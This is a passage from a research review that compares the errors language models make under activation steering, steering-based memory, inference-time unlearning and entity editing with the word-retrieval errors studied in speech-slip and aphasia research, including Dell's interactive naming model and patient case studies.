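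When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features of the Qwen model together, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of content. This happened in 7 of 72 replies, but in only 6 of 2,400 when they disturbed the activations by the same amount in random directions. Suppressing five other sets of three features produced no such recipes in 360 replies. The kind of damage therefore depended on what the researchers removed as well as on how much. A soup recipe has no single right answer, so none of these replies can be classified the way the wrong capital could.

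Steering also seems poorly suited to adding knowledge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting on five categories of behaviour. Steering matched or beat prompting on personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires knowledge about the person. Across all categories, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

### Steering used as memory

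Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested directly whether a steering vector can carry a fact. A model first read a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper", followed by ordinary questions. Jumle saved the change that the statement caused in three late layers:

shift = average of (h with the statement − h with a reference text)

In a later conversation without the statement, the method added this shift back whenever the topic matched, and α again set its strength. The models were Qwen3.5 2B and 9B.

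At low strength, a model asked for the dog's name usually answered that it did not know. At α = 2, it wrote "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". On tasks that needed the fact, such as writing a birthday message to a sister, at most 15% of replies used it properly at any strength, compared with 96% to 98% when the statement was in the prompt. At α = 2, more than 85% of replies mentioned the right word without using it properly, mostly in loops. So as the strength rose, the typical error changed from leaving out the fact to producing broken text, apparently without a stage in which the model gave a wrong name such as Max. The language-model judges also recorded whether a reply asserted a wrong value, so these labels could be used to count substitutions.

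Jumle's explanation is that a model with the statement in its prompt attends to it and extracts what each question needs. The stored shift is a fixed average, added at every position whether or not the reply needs it there. For a fact, this average retains little more than the word to be said, and "Pepper" and its equivalents ranked among the shift's top ten vocabulary items only in the last sixth of the layers. Agarwal's subject directions did much better in late layers, but they were tested on fill-in prompts, where a short answer leaves little room for a loop to appear.

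Jumle stored dislikes such as "I can't stand jazz music" in three ways that differed only in the reference text. Judges scored replies to questions like what to listen to while cooking. A positive change in score means the replies avoided the disliked thing more than they did without the memory.

| What the shift subtracts | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite ("I'm a huge jazz fan") | +0.23 | +0.25 |
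| The average of similar dislikes (rock, classical and so on) | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| The question without any statement | −0.25 | −0.31 |

When the average of similar dislikes was subtracted from a user's statement that they couldn't stand jazz, the 9B model suggested Miles Davis, Bill Evans or Chet Baker. "I can't stand" occurs in the statement and in all the similar dislikes, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves jazz. Subtracting the opposite statement instead cancels jazz and leaves the attitude. When nothing is subtracted, both remain, but the topic has more effect because models represent negation weakly. Liu and colleagues' edits produced a similar error when a model that had been told an actress's mother tongue was not English answered "English".

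This result complicates attempts to locate damage. All three versions changed the same layers at the same strength, but one made the model avoid jazz and the other two made it recommend jazz, so the error came from the content of the vector. The experiment covers only eight dislikes and two models from one family. No human checked the labels, although judges from two other model families gave results in the same direction.

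### Pushing a fact out

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, use a steering method called GUARD-IT to make a model stop giving certain facts. Their main test is TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors. A model learns about all the authors by fine-tuning and must then forget 1% or 5% of the material.

To prepare, the researchers group the texts to be forgotten by topic. They run each group through the model and average the running vector at one layer, about a quarter of the way up. They also compute an average r for the texts that the model should keep. When a question arrives, the method works as follows:

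1. A small separate encoder turns the question into a vector and compares it with the centre of each group. This is the gate. If no cosine similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs as normal.
2. If some groups match, the method averages their vectors to get p, and removes the part of p that points the same way as r.
3. It rescales the result to the typical length of the activations, subtracts a fraction α of it from the running vector, and restores the vector's original length.

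In symbols:

v = p − ((p·r) / (r·r)) r

h′ = (h − αv̂) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv̂‖

where v̂ is the rescaled v. The last factor makes h′ exactly as long as h, so the operation is a pure rotation. With α = 0.2, the usual setting for the smaller Llama models, a vector of equal length at right angles to v̂ would turn by about 11 degrees. The aim is to keep later layers from receiving a vector of unfamiliar size.

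In a test with Llama 3.2 1B, the gate opened for 86% of questions about forgotten authors and 1% of unrelated ones. When Turani and colleagues instead steered every input with a single vector, the model's score on everything it was supposed to retain fell to 0.00.

Their appendix gives answers from three Llama models about one forgotten author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The table paraphrases them.

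| Question | Right answer | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does he write? | He starts with characters and setting | He is private about his habits | He uses personal experience, research and visits | He uses contemplation and personal experience |
| Has he written books besides the two named? | Yes, such as *River of Jasmine* | No | Yes, *Le Jour de Rêve* | He is known for the "Paganism genre" |
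| How did his parents' jobs influence him? | Father a florist, mother a game developer | They shaped his worldview (no job named) | Father a chef, mother a florist | Father a florist, mother a game developer |

Turani and colleagues describe several patterns here. The 3B and 8B models' accounts of the author's writing are plausible substitutions that could apply to any author. The 1B model's replies about his writing and his parents are suppression without substitution, since they acknowledge the author but give no facts. They count as omissions in this report, though they are unusually smooth and a reader could mistake them for answers. The 8B model's correct answer about the parents is incomplete suppression. The gate depends only on the question, so it should have made the same decision for all three models. Since the smaller models' answers changed, the rotation was probably too weak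 for the 8B model.

The 3B model's answer about the parents is the most informative because it contains two kinds of substitution. "Chef" is a same-type substitution, a job that neither parent has. "Florist" is also a job, but it is the father's, and the model assigns it to the mother. This is a same-subject substitution because a fact about the author's family is attached to the wrong relation.

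The researchers explain the plausible substitutions using the usual division of a fact into subject, relation and object. In their account, steering moves the model away from the object but leaves the subject and relation intact, so the model supplies another object that fits. This is reasonable for "chef", but it doesn't explain "florist", where the model kept the memorised object and lost its link to the father.

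A reply that mentions the author and his parents' jobs doesn't show what survived inside the model, because the question already names him and asks about their jobs. The steering vector is averaged over every token of whole texts about the forgotten authors, so it doesn't single out objects. It also acts in the early layers where, according to Geva and colleagues, a model is still collecting properties of the subject, so it could easily weaken information about the author along with his parents' jobs. A model that retained only the fact that it was writing about some novelist might well produce the same generic remarks about experience and research.

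The two explanations predict different rankings of the possible jobs. If steering suppresses the object, "florist" should rank below jobs unrelated to this author. If steering weakens the subject, the jobs should rank roughly as they would for an unknown author. One of the paper's privacy tests comes close to this comparison. Before steering, attacks based on the model's probabilities could distinguish forgotten texts from unseen ones almost perfectly. Afterwards, four of the five attacks failed in the opposite direction, because the steered model assigned lower probabilities to the forgotten texts than to the unseen ones. This looks like active suppression, but general damage from the rotation could have had the same effect, since the gate left the unseen texts unsteered.

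Nine answers are too few to show how common each pattern is. All nine are coherent, but the fluency score across all answers about forgotten authors was 0.06 to 0.10 lower than before steering. In the 1B model, a larger α suppressed more at every layer, and fluency fell noticeably at most layers from α = 0.3. The researchers did not report how the mix of substitutions and omissions changed as α increased.

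### Why a refusal scores badly

An unlearned model could avoid all these false statements by refusing to answer, but refusal scores poorly on TOFU. When Turani and colleagues kept their gate and replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, the 1B model scored 0.13 for forgetting on the 1% set, compared with 0.68 with the rotation and 0.07 before any unlearning.

The score is the harmonic mean of four numbers, each of which rises as the model forgets. Two measure how closely the model can reproduce the memorised text, and one uses the probability of a paraphrase of the right answer. The fourth is 1 minus the truth ratio:

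truth ratio = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong))

where P(right) is the probability of a paraphrased right answer and P(wrong) that of an altered, false one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives them 0.03 and 0.01. The truth ratio is 0.75 whether the model would have written the right answer, a wrong one or an apology. An instruction to refuse changes what the model writes but leaves these probabilities largely in place. The rotation changes them.

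The benchmark's ideal is a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. It has learned to answer questions about similar authors, so it will presumably guess rather than refuse, and its guesses will often be plausible but false. On the 1% set, a statistical test found no significant difference between the truth ratios of the rotated model and the ideal model (p = 0.77), but it did find one between the refusing model and the ideal (p = 0.003). On the 5% set, both models differed significantly from the ideal.

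| Llama 3.2 1B, 1% set | Forgetting | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the authors | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Refusal behind the gate | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Rotation behind the gate | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GRUN-GA, a trained edit behind its own gate | 0.99 | 0.24 |

GRUN-GA gets the best forgetting score by producing largely broken text. Turani and colleagues exclude such models from their rankings, but the forgetting score alone ranks broken text above substituted answers, and substituted answers far above refusals. MUSE, a benchmark built from real news and books, has no fluency measure, so a model that can no longer write coherently scores zero for remembered content, the same as a model that has forgotten selectively.

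The refusal control's overlap with the true answers was oddly high, at 0.80 on a common measure of shared wording, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the model before unlearning. If that measure used the model's own replies, this would mean that the small model often ignored the instruction and answered anyway. A control that refused more reliably would be fairer, but it would still be at a disadvantage because the score relies on probabilities.

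Turani and colleagues treat the difference as what separates a guardrail from real unlearning. However, their own method leaves the fact in the weights, and removing the stored vectors restores the original model. Whether a false answer is better than a refusal depends on the purpose. A refusal can reveal that there is something to hide, but if the forgotten person were real, "his father was a chef" would be a new false claim about him. Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view and count "I don't know" as success in their erasure task.

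Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, classify answers after unlearning as factual, non-factual (plausible but incorrect), or hallucinations, which include both fabrications unrelated to the topic and incoherent text. This distinguishes plausible errors from nonsense, but it doesn't divide the plausible errors by type or separate the two kinds of hallucination.

The researchers compared two methods that change a model's weights. WHP trains the model to continue prompts about the forgotten topic with generic text. GA+KL directly lowers the probability of the forgotten answers while keeping other outputs steady. The topics were Harry Potter and US senators, and the four models had 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they measured entanglement, which is roughly the number of well-connected names in the question, and correlated it with factual recall.

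| | Correlation between entanglement and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Well-connected facts were still the most likely to survive after WHP, but they were the most likely to disappear after GA+KL. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts on the list, so GA+KL damages it repeatedly. The correlations after GA+KL were weak, accounting for at most about 6% of the variation, but they were negative in all eight combinations of model and topic. Whether a fact disappears may therefore depend as much on the suppression method as on how the model stored the fact.

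### Replacing an entity's representation

REMEDI, the method in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, replaces the vector at an entity's name with a new one:

z = h(entity) + W h(attribute) + b

The attribute vector comes from the language model's representation of a phrase such as "plays the oboe". Training finds W and b but doesn't change the language model's weights. For famous entities in GPT-J, making the replacement at layer 1 had the intended effect in 98.2% of tests.

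After they placed Wiener schnitzel in Japan, the model described it as a Japanese anime series. This is a subject replacement, although they had not supplied an anime series. The model kept the name, added "Japanese", and apparently switched to a kind of thing that is often Japanese. When they made Munich the twin city of London, the model wrote that "London is a city in Munich". This output included the new object but changed the relation from twinning to location. When they turned a footballer into a quarterback, the model gave the player's greatest strength as "quarterback quarterback quarterback", much like the example of Pepper the dog.

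Inserting an attribute can also change others that follow from it, as when Jeanne Moreau's Polish nationality spread to her teacher. After Leonhard Euler's field was changed to opera, the output described him as a composer born in Venice. In a separate experiment with ordinary nouns, adding a feature raised the probability of features that usually go with it. For example, adding "made of metal" to an olive made "shiny" more likely. The average increase was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 when the prompt stated the feature instead.

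To measure how much an edit changes the way the model describes an entity, the researchers compared its descriptions before and after the change. The similarity score was 24.8 for REMEDI, 40.5 when they only put the new fact in the prompt, and 7.5 when they swapped in the name of a different entity. REMEDI's score is about halfway between the other two. The size of the change may partly explain this, since the new vector was sometimes more than twice as long as the old one. GUARD-IT avoids this problem because it rotates the vector, which leaves its length unchanged.

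Some of the oddities have causes other than REMEDI. GPT-J also repeated itself when the new statement was simply included in its prompt, and for 816 of the 5,000 test facts it had not preferred the true answer before any edit. After an edit that changed the network of the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* to CBS, the model dated the show to 1972, but it may already have been wrong about the date.

### Counts and controls

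The studies that come closest to a controlled test of factual errors under steering don't classify the errors by type. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes steering along a direction associated with correct answers on 617 held-out questions. Moving the steering strength from its most negative value to its most positive changed the score by 9.1 percentage points, while random and orthogonal directions had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but the answers were scored only as right or wrong.

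*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the rate of incorrect answers at several steering strengths in seven fine-tuned models. The rate changed only slightly, with no consistent trend. The researchers scored each reply by how closely its meaning matched correct and incorrect reference answers. This method is unreliable for broken text, so breakdown in the model's output can distort the measured rate. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether the steering direction caused errors.

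None of these studies counts the classes of wrong answer to factual questions at each steering strength alongside the same counts for random directions. GUARD-IT would be a convenient place to start, because its gate already selects the questions and its rotation has a definite angle. An experiment could try a random rotation through the same angle on the same authors and classify whole replies, in case the model corrects itself partway.

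## What speech errors and aphasia show about word retrieval

Psychologists who study naming show people a fixed set of pictures, sort the responses by type and compare the totals with what chance would produce. Research on steered models still lacks this kind of count. Healthy speakers make few errors. Levelt (1993) cites a count of 86 wrongly chosen words and 105 other slips in 200,000 words of speech, about one slip per thousand words. People with aphasia make far more errors, but using these errors to understand healthy speech assumes that brain damage weakens the speech system without reorganising it.

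### Choosing a word and finding its sounds

Most researchers divide word retrieval into two steps. The speaker first uses the intended meaning to select a word, then retrieves its sounds. Many theories call the product of the first step a lemma, an abstract entry that contains grammatical information, such as whether the word is a noun, but no sounds. Saying "dog" for "cat" looks like an error in the first step, and saying "cap" looks like an error in the second.

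Early evidence came from collections of slips. Victoria Fromkin (1971) argued that slips follow the rules of the language. One speaker turned "a current argument" into "an arrent curgument", so the choice between "a" and "an" must have come after the sounds moved. Merrill Garrett (1975) noticed that exchanges of words and exchanges of sounds follow different patterns. *How Many Levels of Processing Are There in Lexical Access?* (Caramazza, 1997) gives examples of both. In "writing a mother to my letter", two nouns from different phrases change places, and in "a real rack pat", two neighbouring words swap their first sounds. Exchanged words usually belong to the same grammatical class and need not sound alike, whereas exchanged sounds usually resemble each other and come from the same phrase, often from words of different classes. Separate processes for arranging words by grammar and for arranging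 sounds would explain the difference.

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the speaker seems to stop between selecting a word and retrieving its sounds. Brown and McNeill (1966) read students definitions of rare words and questioned those who felt sure they knew the word but couldn't say it. Students searching for "sextant" offered words with similar meanings, such as "compass", and words with similar sounds, such as "sextet". Across the experiment, students in this state guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time.

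Some people with anomia, difficulty finding words, know the grammatical gender of a noun they can't say. Caramazza cites a French speaker who gave the right gender for 13 of 14 such nouns. Dante, an Italian speaker, was almost always right about gender but couldn't pick the noun's first or last sound from two options.

Naming times also fit this order. In the picture-word interference task, people name a picture while ignoring a word they see or hear. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim write in *Word Production* that words related in meaning have their strongest effect earlier than words related in sound.

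### One-way and two-way activation

Joe Biden once referred to the pope as the "president". Both words name powerful offices, and both begin with "p". A single slip could easily be a coincidence, but in their chapter, Dell and colleagues report that in large collections of errors from healthy and aphasic speakers, wrong words related in meaning to the intended word also share sounds with it more often than chance predicts. This mixed-error effect would be surprising if sounds played no part until the speaker had chosen a word.

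Gary Dell's interactive model explains the effect by letting activation flow in both directions. Its network has a layer of semantic features, a layer of words and a layer of phonemes, the individual speech sounds. At each time step, a unit keeps part of its activation and adds what it receives from its neighbours:

aⱼ(t) = (1 − q) aⱼ(t − 1) + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(t − 1) + noise

Here aⱼ(t) is the activation of unit j at time t, q is the rate of decay, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j. All the connections are positive, so a unit loses activation mainly through decay. Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues (2003), in *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production*, describe how the model names a cat:

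1. It activates the semantic features of "cat".
2. Activation spreads for eight time steps.
3. The model selects the most active word of the right grammatical class, here a noun.
4. It gives that word a large boost, and activation spreads for another eight steps.
5. It selects the most active first consonant, vowel and last consonant.

The network contains only six words. Each has ten features, and words related in meaning share three of them. If every feature of "cat" has activation a and every connection has weight w, the features send 10wa to "cat" and 3wa to "dog" in one step. Lowering the weight shrinks the difference of 7wa, so noise can more easily make "dog" more active than "cat".

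"Rat" has a further advantage over "dog". As "cat" becomes active, it activates its vowel and final "t", which send activation back to every word that contains them. "Rat" therefore receives support from both meaning and sound, which produces the mixed-error effect. "Mat" receives support from sound alone. When the model produces "mat", it may have selected the wrong word in the first step, or it may have selected "cat" correctly and then retrieved "m" in place of "c", and the output alone doesn't show which.

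*A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) describes a system in which activation doesn't flow back from sounds to words. In its computer model, WEAVER++, a concept such as "cat" is a single unit that activates related concepts and, through them, the lemmas of their names. The model selects a lemma only if it matches the intended concept and is sufficiently more active than its rivals. An active rival such as "dog" delays the selection of "cat" but doesn't replace it, because the matching rule prevents all errors unless researchers add a way for it to fail. The model therefore explains naming times better than errors. Its supporters attribute the mixed-error effect to speakers' checks on their own planned speech, since speakers should miss "rat" in place of "cat" more easily than "dog" in place of "cat".

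In the original version of WEAVER++, the sounds of a word become active only after its lemma has been selected. Peterson and Savoy tested this in 1998 with pictures such as a couch, which their participants almost never called a sofa. On some trials, they interrupted the naming with a printed word to read aloud. When the word appeared 150 milliseconds after the picture, participants read "soda" and "count" faster than an unrelated word, by similar amounts. So the sounds of "sofa" had become active along with those of "couch". Later versions of WEAVER++ allow activation to reach a word's sounds before its lemma is selected, but the experiment doesn't show that activation also flows back from sounds to lemmas.

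Rapp and Goldrick (2000) tested five theories against the errors of healthy speakers and three patients, and favoured limited interaction. In their model, as Ruml and colleagues describe it, words don't send activation back to semantic features, and damage is extra noise at one chosen level. It matched their patients more closely than Dell's model, and over a wider range of settings. Researchers still dispute which way activation flows, and Mascelloni and colleagues call it unclear after four decades of research.

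### Sorting the errors of patients

The Philadelphia Naming Test has 175 pictures. Researchers who use it with Dell's model sort the first response to each picture into one of six categories.

| Response to a picture of a cat | Category | Relation to "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Correct | The expected name |
| "dog" | Semantic error | Related in meaning |
| "hat" | Formal error | A real word with a similar sound |
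| "rat" | Mixed error | Related in meaning and sound |
| "log" | Unrelated error | A real word with neither relation |
| "dat" | Nonword | Not a word |

Semantic errors are a broad category. *Using word-picture verification to inform language impairment locus in chronic post-stroke aphasia* includes "dog", "pet", "tabby" and "whiskers" as semantic errors for "cat". "Dog" resembles a same-type substitution, while "whiskers" is closer to a same-subject substitution because it names part of a cat.

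Swiderski, Laconi and colleagues distinguish taxonomic errors, such as "cat" for "dog", from thematic errors, such as "leash" for "dog". This difference may help to locate brain damage. In a large group of stroke patients, Myrna Schwartz and colleagues linked taxonomic errors to damage in the left anterior temporal lobe and thematic errors to damage further back, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. *The Nature and Neural Correlates of Semantic Association versus Conceptual Similarity* reports that people with semantic dementia, a progressive loss of knowledge about meaning, rarely make associative errors such as "whiskers". People whose semantic problems follow a stroke make a mixture of errors. But the same paper reports that both kinds of relation rely on one network in healthy people, so the two kinds of error need not come from separate stores of knowledge.

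Dell's model always produces an answer, so researchers have to decide how to count a patient's missing answers. *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* describes a common solution, which distributes descriptions and missing answers across the five error types in proportion to the patient's other errors. Suppose a patient names 60% of the pictures correctly, makes semantic errors on 15%, produces nonwords for 5% and says nothing for 20%. After the adjustment, semantic errors make up 30% and nonwords 10%. This preserves the ratio between them but hides the patient's tendency to say nothing. A similar adjustment to the outputs of steered models would also hide omissions.

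### Fitting the model to patients

In *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers* (1997), Dell and his colleagues fitted the model to 21 patients by changing two numbers, the strength of every connection and the rate of decay. They assumed damage affects the whole network. They also proposed that aphasia differs from healthy speech in degree, as Freud had argued in 1891. A patient's errors should therefore get closer to a random pattern as the damage gets more severe.

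If English speakers lost all control over sounds and words, their responses would follow a random pattern. By one estimate, about 80% would be nonwords, 10% unrelated words, 9% formal errors, 1% semantic errors and 0.4% mixed errors. A patient who makes many semantic errors must therefore still be using information about meaning. The same inference is much weaker when a language model names the wrong capital, because the question alone makes capitals likely answers.

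Foygel and Dell (2000), in *Models of impaired lexical access in speech production*, replaced the two numbers with two weights, s for the connections between meaning and words and p for those between words and sounds. This version fitted the existing patients' data as well as the first one did, and it also lets one step fail while the other still works. *Unification of behavioural, computational and neural accounts of word production errors* associates a low s broadly with wrong words and a low p mainly with nonwords.

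Schwartz, Dell and colleagues applied this version to 94 patients in 2006. For each patient, they chose the values of s and p that brought the model closest to the observed mix of responses. Across all patients, the fitted models explained 94.5% of the variance in the proportions of the six responses. The chapter by Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim gives one patient as an example.

| Response | Patient | Model |
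|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58% | 55% |
| Semantic | 2% | 2% |
| Formal | 3% | 6% |
| Mixed | 1% | 2% |
| Unrelated | 1% | 1% |
| Nonword | 35% | 34% |

The fitted values were s = 0.034 and p = 0.011. For healthy speakers, both are between about 0.04 and 0.06, so in the model, most of this patient's damage is in the retrieval of sounds. The typical difference between model and patient is about two percentage points, but the model predicts twice as many formal errors as the patient made. Formal errors are rare, so this mismatch has little effect on the overall fit.

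A better test of the fitted values is whether they predict performance on a new task. People repeating a word they have just heard may not need the step from meaning to word, so the researchers ran only the second step, with the values from picture naming. They predicted that this patient would repeat 57% of words correctly, but the actual figure was 74%. The model also had no way to repeat unfamiliar sounds, yet the patient could repeat 15% of nonwords. The researchers then added a direct route from heard to spoken sounds and set its strength from the nonword score. The revised model predicted 75% for real words, which is impressively close, but it needed an extra route and the result of an extra test.

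Ruml and Caramazza (2000) concluded in *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access* that the 1997 version of the model fitted the data poorly and that its main claims would not follow even from a good fit. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues (2000) replied in *The Role of Computational Models in Neuropsychological Investigations of Language* that this analysis was "completely at odds" with how psychologists use models.

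Ruml and colleagues then tested 50 Italian patients on 128 pictures and modelled their responses with a network rebuilt for Italian. A version of Foygel and Dell's model without feedback fitted the responses as well as the interactive one, so the fits aren't evidence that activation flows both ways. Some patients also seemed to have damage to only one part of the system, and their errors did not move towards the random pattern. This counts against the assumption that damage affects the whole network, which Foygel and Dell had already dropped. These results don't rule out using s and p to summarise a patient's errors, since that doesn't depend on feedback.

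Schwartz's group used brain scans to look for the lesions behind semantic errors in 64 patients with damage to the left hemisphere (Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute [MRRI], 2016). After accounting for comprehension problems, the researchers found the strongest link with damage towards the front and middle of the left temporal lobe. This is direct evidence that the type of error can carry information about where the damage is. But the correlation is across a group, and individual patients can make the same errors for quite different reasons.

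### The same error from different damage

Researchers usually infer the source of a speech error from the type of error. *Deficits in lexical and semantic processing* (Shelton and Caramazza, 1999) gives the example of patients who see a chair. A patient who says "share" may have found the right word but failed to assemble its sounds. One who says "table" can evidently produce words well and may have selected the wrong one.

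Caramazza and Hillis (1990) described patients who complicate the second inference. One of them, RGB, made errors on 32% of pictures when speaking, most of them semantic, but only spelling mistakes when writing. For example, RGB called a clam an "octopus" but wrote "clam" correctly. A second patient, HW, showed almost the same pattern, with 26% errors in speech. Both understood spoken words perfectly in the tests. If RGB had lost part of the meaning of "clam", the written answers should have contained semantic errors too.

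Hillis, Rapp and colleagues describe another patient, KE, in *Selective impairment of semantics in lexical processing*. Unlike RGB, KE made semantic errors at very similar rates in speaking, writing, reading and comprehension, and when naming objects by touch. The simplest explanation is damage to the meanings that all these tasks share. A fourth patient, RCM, had the reverse of RGB's problem and could say "eagle" but wrote "owl".

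| Patient | Spoken naming | Written naming | Understanding spoken words | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KE | Semantic errors | Semantic errors | Semantic errors | Meaning |
| RGB | 32% errors, mostly semantic | No semantic errors | Perfect | Access to spoken words |
| RCM | Perfect | 47% errors, mostly semantic | Perfect | Access to written words |

Caramazza uses such patients to argue that speech and writing do not share a lemma. On his account, the meaning of "clam" also partly activates related words, separately for speech and writing. If the spoken form of "clam" is unavailable, a patient can say a related word instead and still write "clam" correctly. *Semantic errors as neuropsychological evidence* describes patients who say one word and write another on a single naming attempt, sometimes making a different semantic error in each.

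Defenders of the lemma reply that a patient might select the right lemma, fail to find its sounds, and then choose a related word to say something informative. About half of the responses counted as RGB's semantic errors were descriptions, such as "what you wear at night" for pajamas, which look like deliberate attempts to help the listener. The dispute over the lemma is unresolved, but both explanations place RGB's problem after the meaning stage. A semantic error can therefore come from a failure to reach a word's form, even though in the simple two-step scheme such a failure should produce errors like "cap" for "cat".

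The failure can also come earlier. Shelton and Caramazza discuss DHY, who named only 2 of 47 objects by sight but 44 of 47 by other means, such as touch. With pictures, DHY did well on easy tests of meaning but scored only 50% to 88% on tests that needed more detail, such as choosing the two most closely related items from a light switch, a light bulb and a traffic light. DHY had no difficulty with the same tests when they didn't use pictures. The knowledge was intact, but sight didn't give full access to it. The easy tests alone would not have revealed this, which is a reason for some caution in calling any patient's comprehension perfect.

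In each of these cases, researchers located the problem by changing how they presented the question or how the patient answered. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to ask about the same fact in several ways. If the model gives or accepts "Lisbon" as Spain's capital in every form of the question, including true-or-false judgements, the problem more likely lies in something those forms share.

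Howard and Orchard-Lisle (1984) studied JCU, a woman with severe aphasia who could name very few pictures unaided but did much better when she heard the first sound of the name. A misleading first sound could lead her to say the name of something related instead. For example, she might say "lion" when shown a tiger and given the sound "l".

The effect of the correct hints suggests that JCU had not lost the words. This agrees with the prevailing view, as described in *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia*, that word-finding failures in aphasia mostly reflect trouble reaching words that are still there. The effect of the misleading hints suggests that several related words were almost equally available, so a small amount of extra activation from sound could determine which one she said. In Dell's model, the features of a tiger activate both "tiger" and "lion", and the "l" then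 adds activation to "lion" but not to "tiger". "Lamp" also begins with "l", but the picture doesn't activate it. Researchers could easily test steered models in the same way, by supplying the first letter of the right capital or of a wrong one.

### Proper names

The names of people and places are the closest human counterpart to the objects of edited facts, and they are unusually hard to retrieve. In 1988, Semenza and Zettin described a patient with proper-name anomia, known as PC, who could name ordinary objects but not people or cities, although he could give accurate information about them. PC knew whom or what he meant, so his difficulty was in getting from that knowledge to the name.

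One common explanation is that a name carries very little meaning. A person's job as a baker is connected with bread, ovens and early mornings, while the surname Baker has only an arbitrary link to the person who has it. If that link fails, nothing else leads to the name. This makes an omission more likely than a substitution, and patients such as PC can often describe a person without offering another name.

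Healthy speakers do substitute names, however. Deffler and colleagues (2016) asked more than 1,700 people, over five studies, about occasions when someone had called a familiar person by the wrong name. The wrong name usually belonged to someone in the same social category, with relatives called by other relatives' names and friends by other friends' names. Similarity in sound also contributed, but less than shared category.

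These results rely on people's memories, and people may remember some mistakes better than others. Still, the results are consistent with a system that identifies the right kind of person and then selects the wrong individual's name, much as "Rome" is the right type of answer but belongs to Italy. The category here is personal, though, because a daughter and a sister are grouped by their relation to the speaker, which no dictionary definition of either name would include.

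*Parents Accidentally Substitute Similar Sounding Sibling Names More Often than Dissimilar Names* finds that sound affects errors even within a single family, where everyone belongs to the same social category. Because some families deliberately choose similar names, such as Jason and Justin, a raw count of similar-sounding errors would prove little, and the comparison has to be between children whose names resemble each other and children whose names don't. *Similarities between the target and the intruder* notes that errors are especially likely when meaning and sound both match, the same pattern as in "rat" for "cat". It also discusses errors that a speaker repeatedly makes with the same person. Random noise at the moment of speaking wouldn't explain these well, since it should produce a different name on another day.

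### Repeated words and learning

In a typical case of perseveration, a patient correctly names a dog and then calls a bat a "dog" too. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim report that the wrong words tend to match the patient's most recent responses even when researchers change the timing. Lingering activation of "dog" from the previous picture does not easily explain this, because activation fades quickly and a longer pause should help.

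Oppenheim, Dell and Schwartz (2010) proposed that the earlier response leaves a more lasting trace because every act of naming is also a small act of learning. Their model covers only the step from meaning to word. After each picture, it adjusts the connections from the active features using an error-based rule, which in its simplest form is:

Δw = η x (d − a)

Here Δw is the change in the connection between a feature and a word, η is the learning rate, x is the activation of the feature, and a is the activation of the word. The desired value d is 1 for the right word and 0 for every other word. Suppose the picture shows a dog, the feature "mammal" has activation 1, and η is 0.1. If "dog" has activation 0.6, its connection to "mammal" grows by 0.04. If "bat" has activation 0.3, its connection shrinks by 0.03. If "table" has activation 0, its connection doesn't change.

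When a bat appears next, "bat" has a weaker connection to "mammal" and "dog" has a stronger one. A healthy speaker will usually still say "bat", but a little more slowly. The model represents brain damage as extra noise, which may lead it to select "dog", or to select nothing because no word is clearly ahead. The same mechanism can therefore produce a slow correct answer, a semantic error or an omission. If a whale follows, the connection between "whale" and "mammal" has already weakened twice.

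The evidence fits this pattern fairly well. *Cumulative semantic interference is blind to morphological complexity* reviews experiments in which healthy people name pictures from a category such as furniture, with two to eight other pictures in between. They take steadily longer to name each further item from the category, regardless of how many pictures separate the items. Patients make more semantic errors and omissions as they name related pictures. Dell and colleagues also mention signs that the slowing lasts for an hour, which is far too long for leftover activation to explain it.

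An alternative account also involves learning but attributes the effect to competition during word selection. As *What can Written-Words Tell us About Lexical Retrieval in Speech Production?* explains, naming a cat makes "cat" a stronger competitor when a dog appears later. Oppenheim and colleagues found that their model reproduced the effect without competitive selection, because weakening the rival words was enough to produce it. Such competition is therefore unnecessary in the model, though speakers may still use it.

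Two other findings are hard to explain with the learning account. Under that account, people who repeatedly name the same small set of related pictures should get slower each round. *The Role of Task-Specific Response Strategies in Blocked-Cyclic Naming* reports that in most studies of healthy speakers, the slowing appears in the second round and then stops growing, perhaps because people learn which few words to expect. Navarrete, Benavides-Varela and colleagues (2021), in *Cumulative semantic cost without successful naming*, tested 229 children aged 4 to 11 and found that the slowing doesn't require successful naming of the earlier pictures. If learning works by strengthening the word just produced, it is unclear what the children learned from pictures they failed to name.

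If the learning account is right, then in both perseveration and intrusions after an edit, a connection stays stronger and favours one answer when the same features become active again. But ordinary ROME edits have no separate term for weakening the old answer. KELE adds one, which brings it closer to the human model, but its suppression acts through the edited subject's vector. After an edit to the capital of France, "Paris" should therefore become harder to retrieve mainly in questions about France. In the human model, by contrast, "bat" becomes harder to retrieve whenever the speaker relies on the features it shares with "dog".

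## Language models damaged on purpose and scored with aphasia tests

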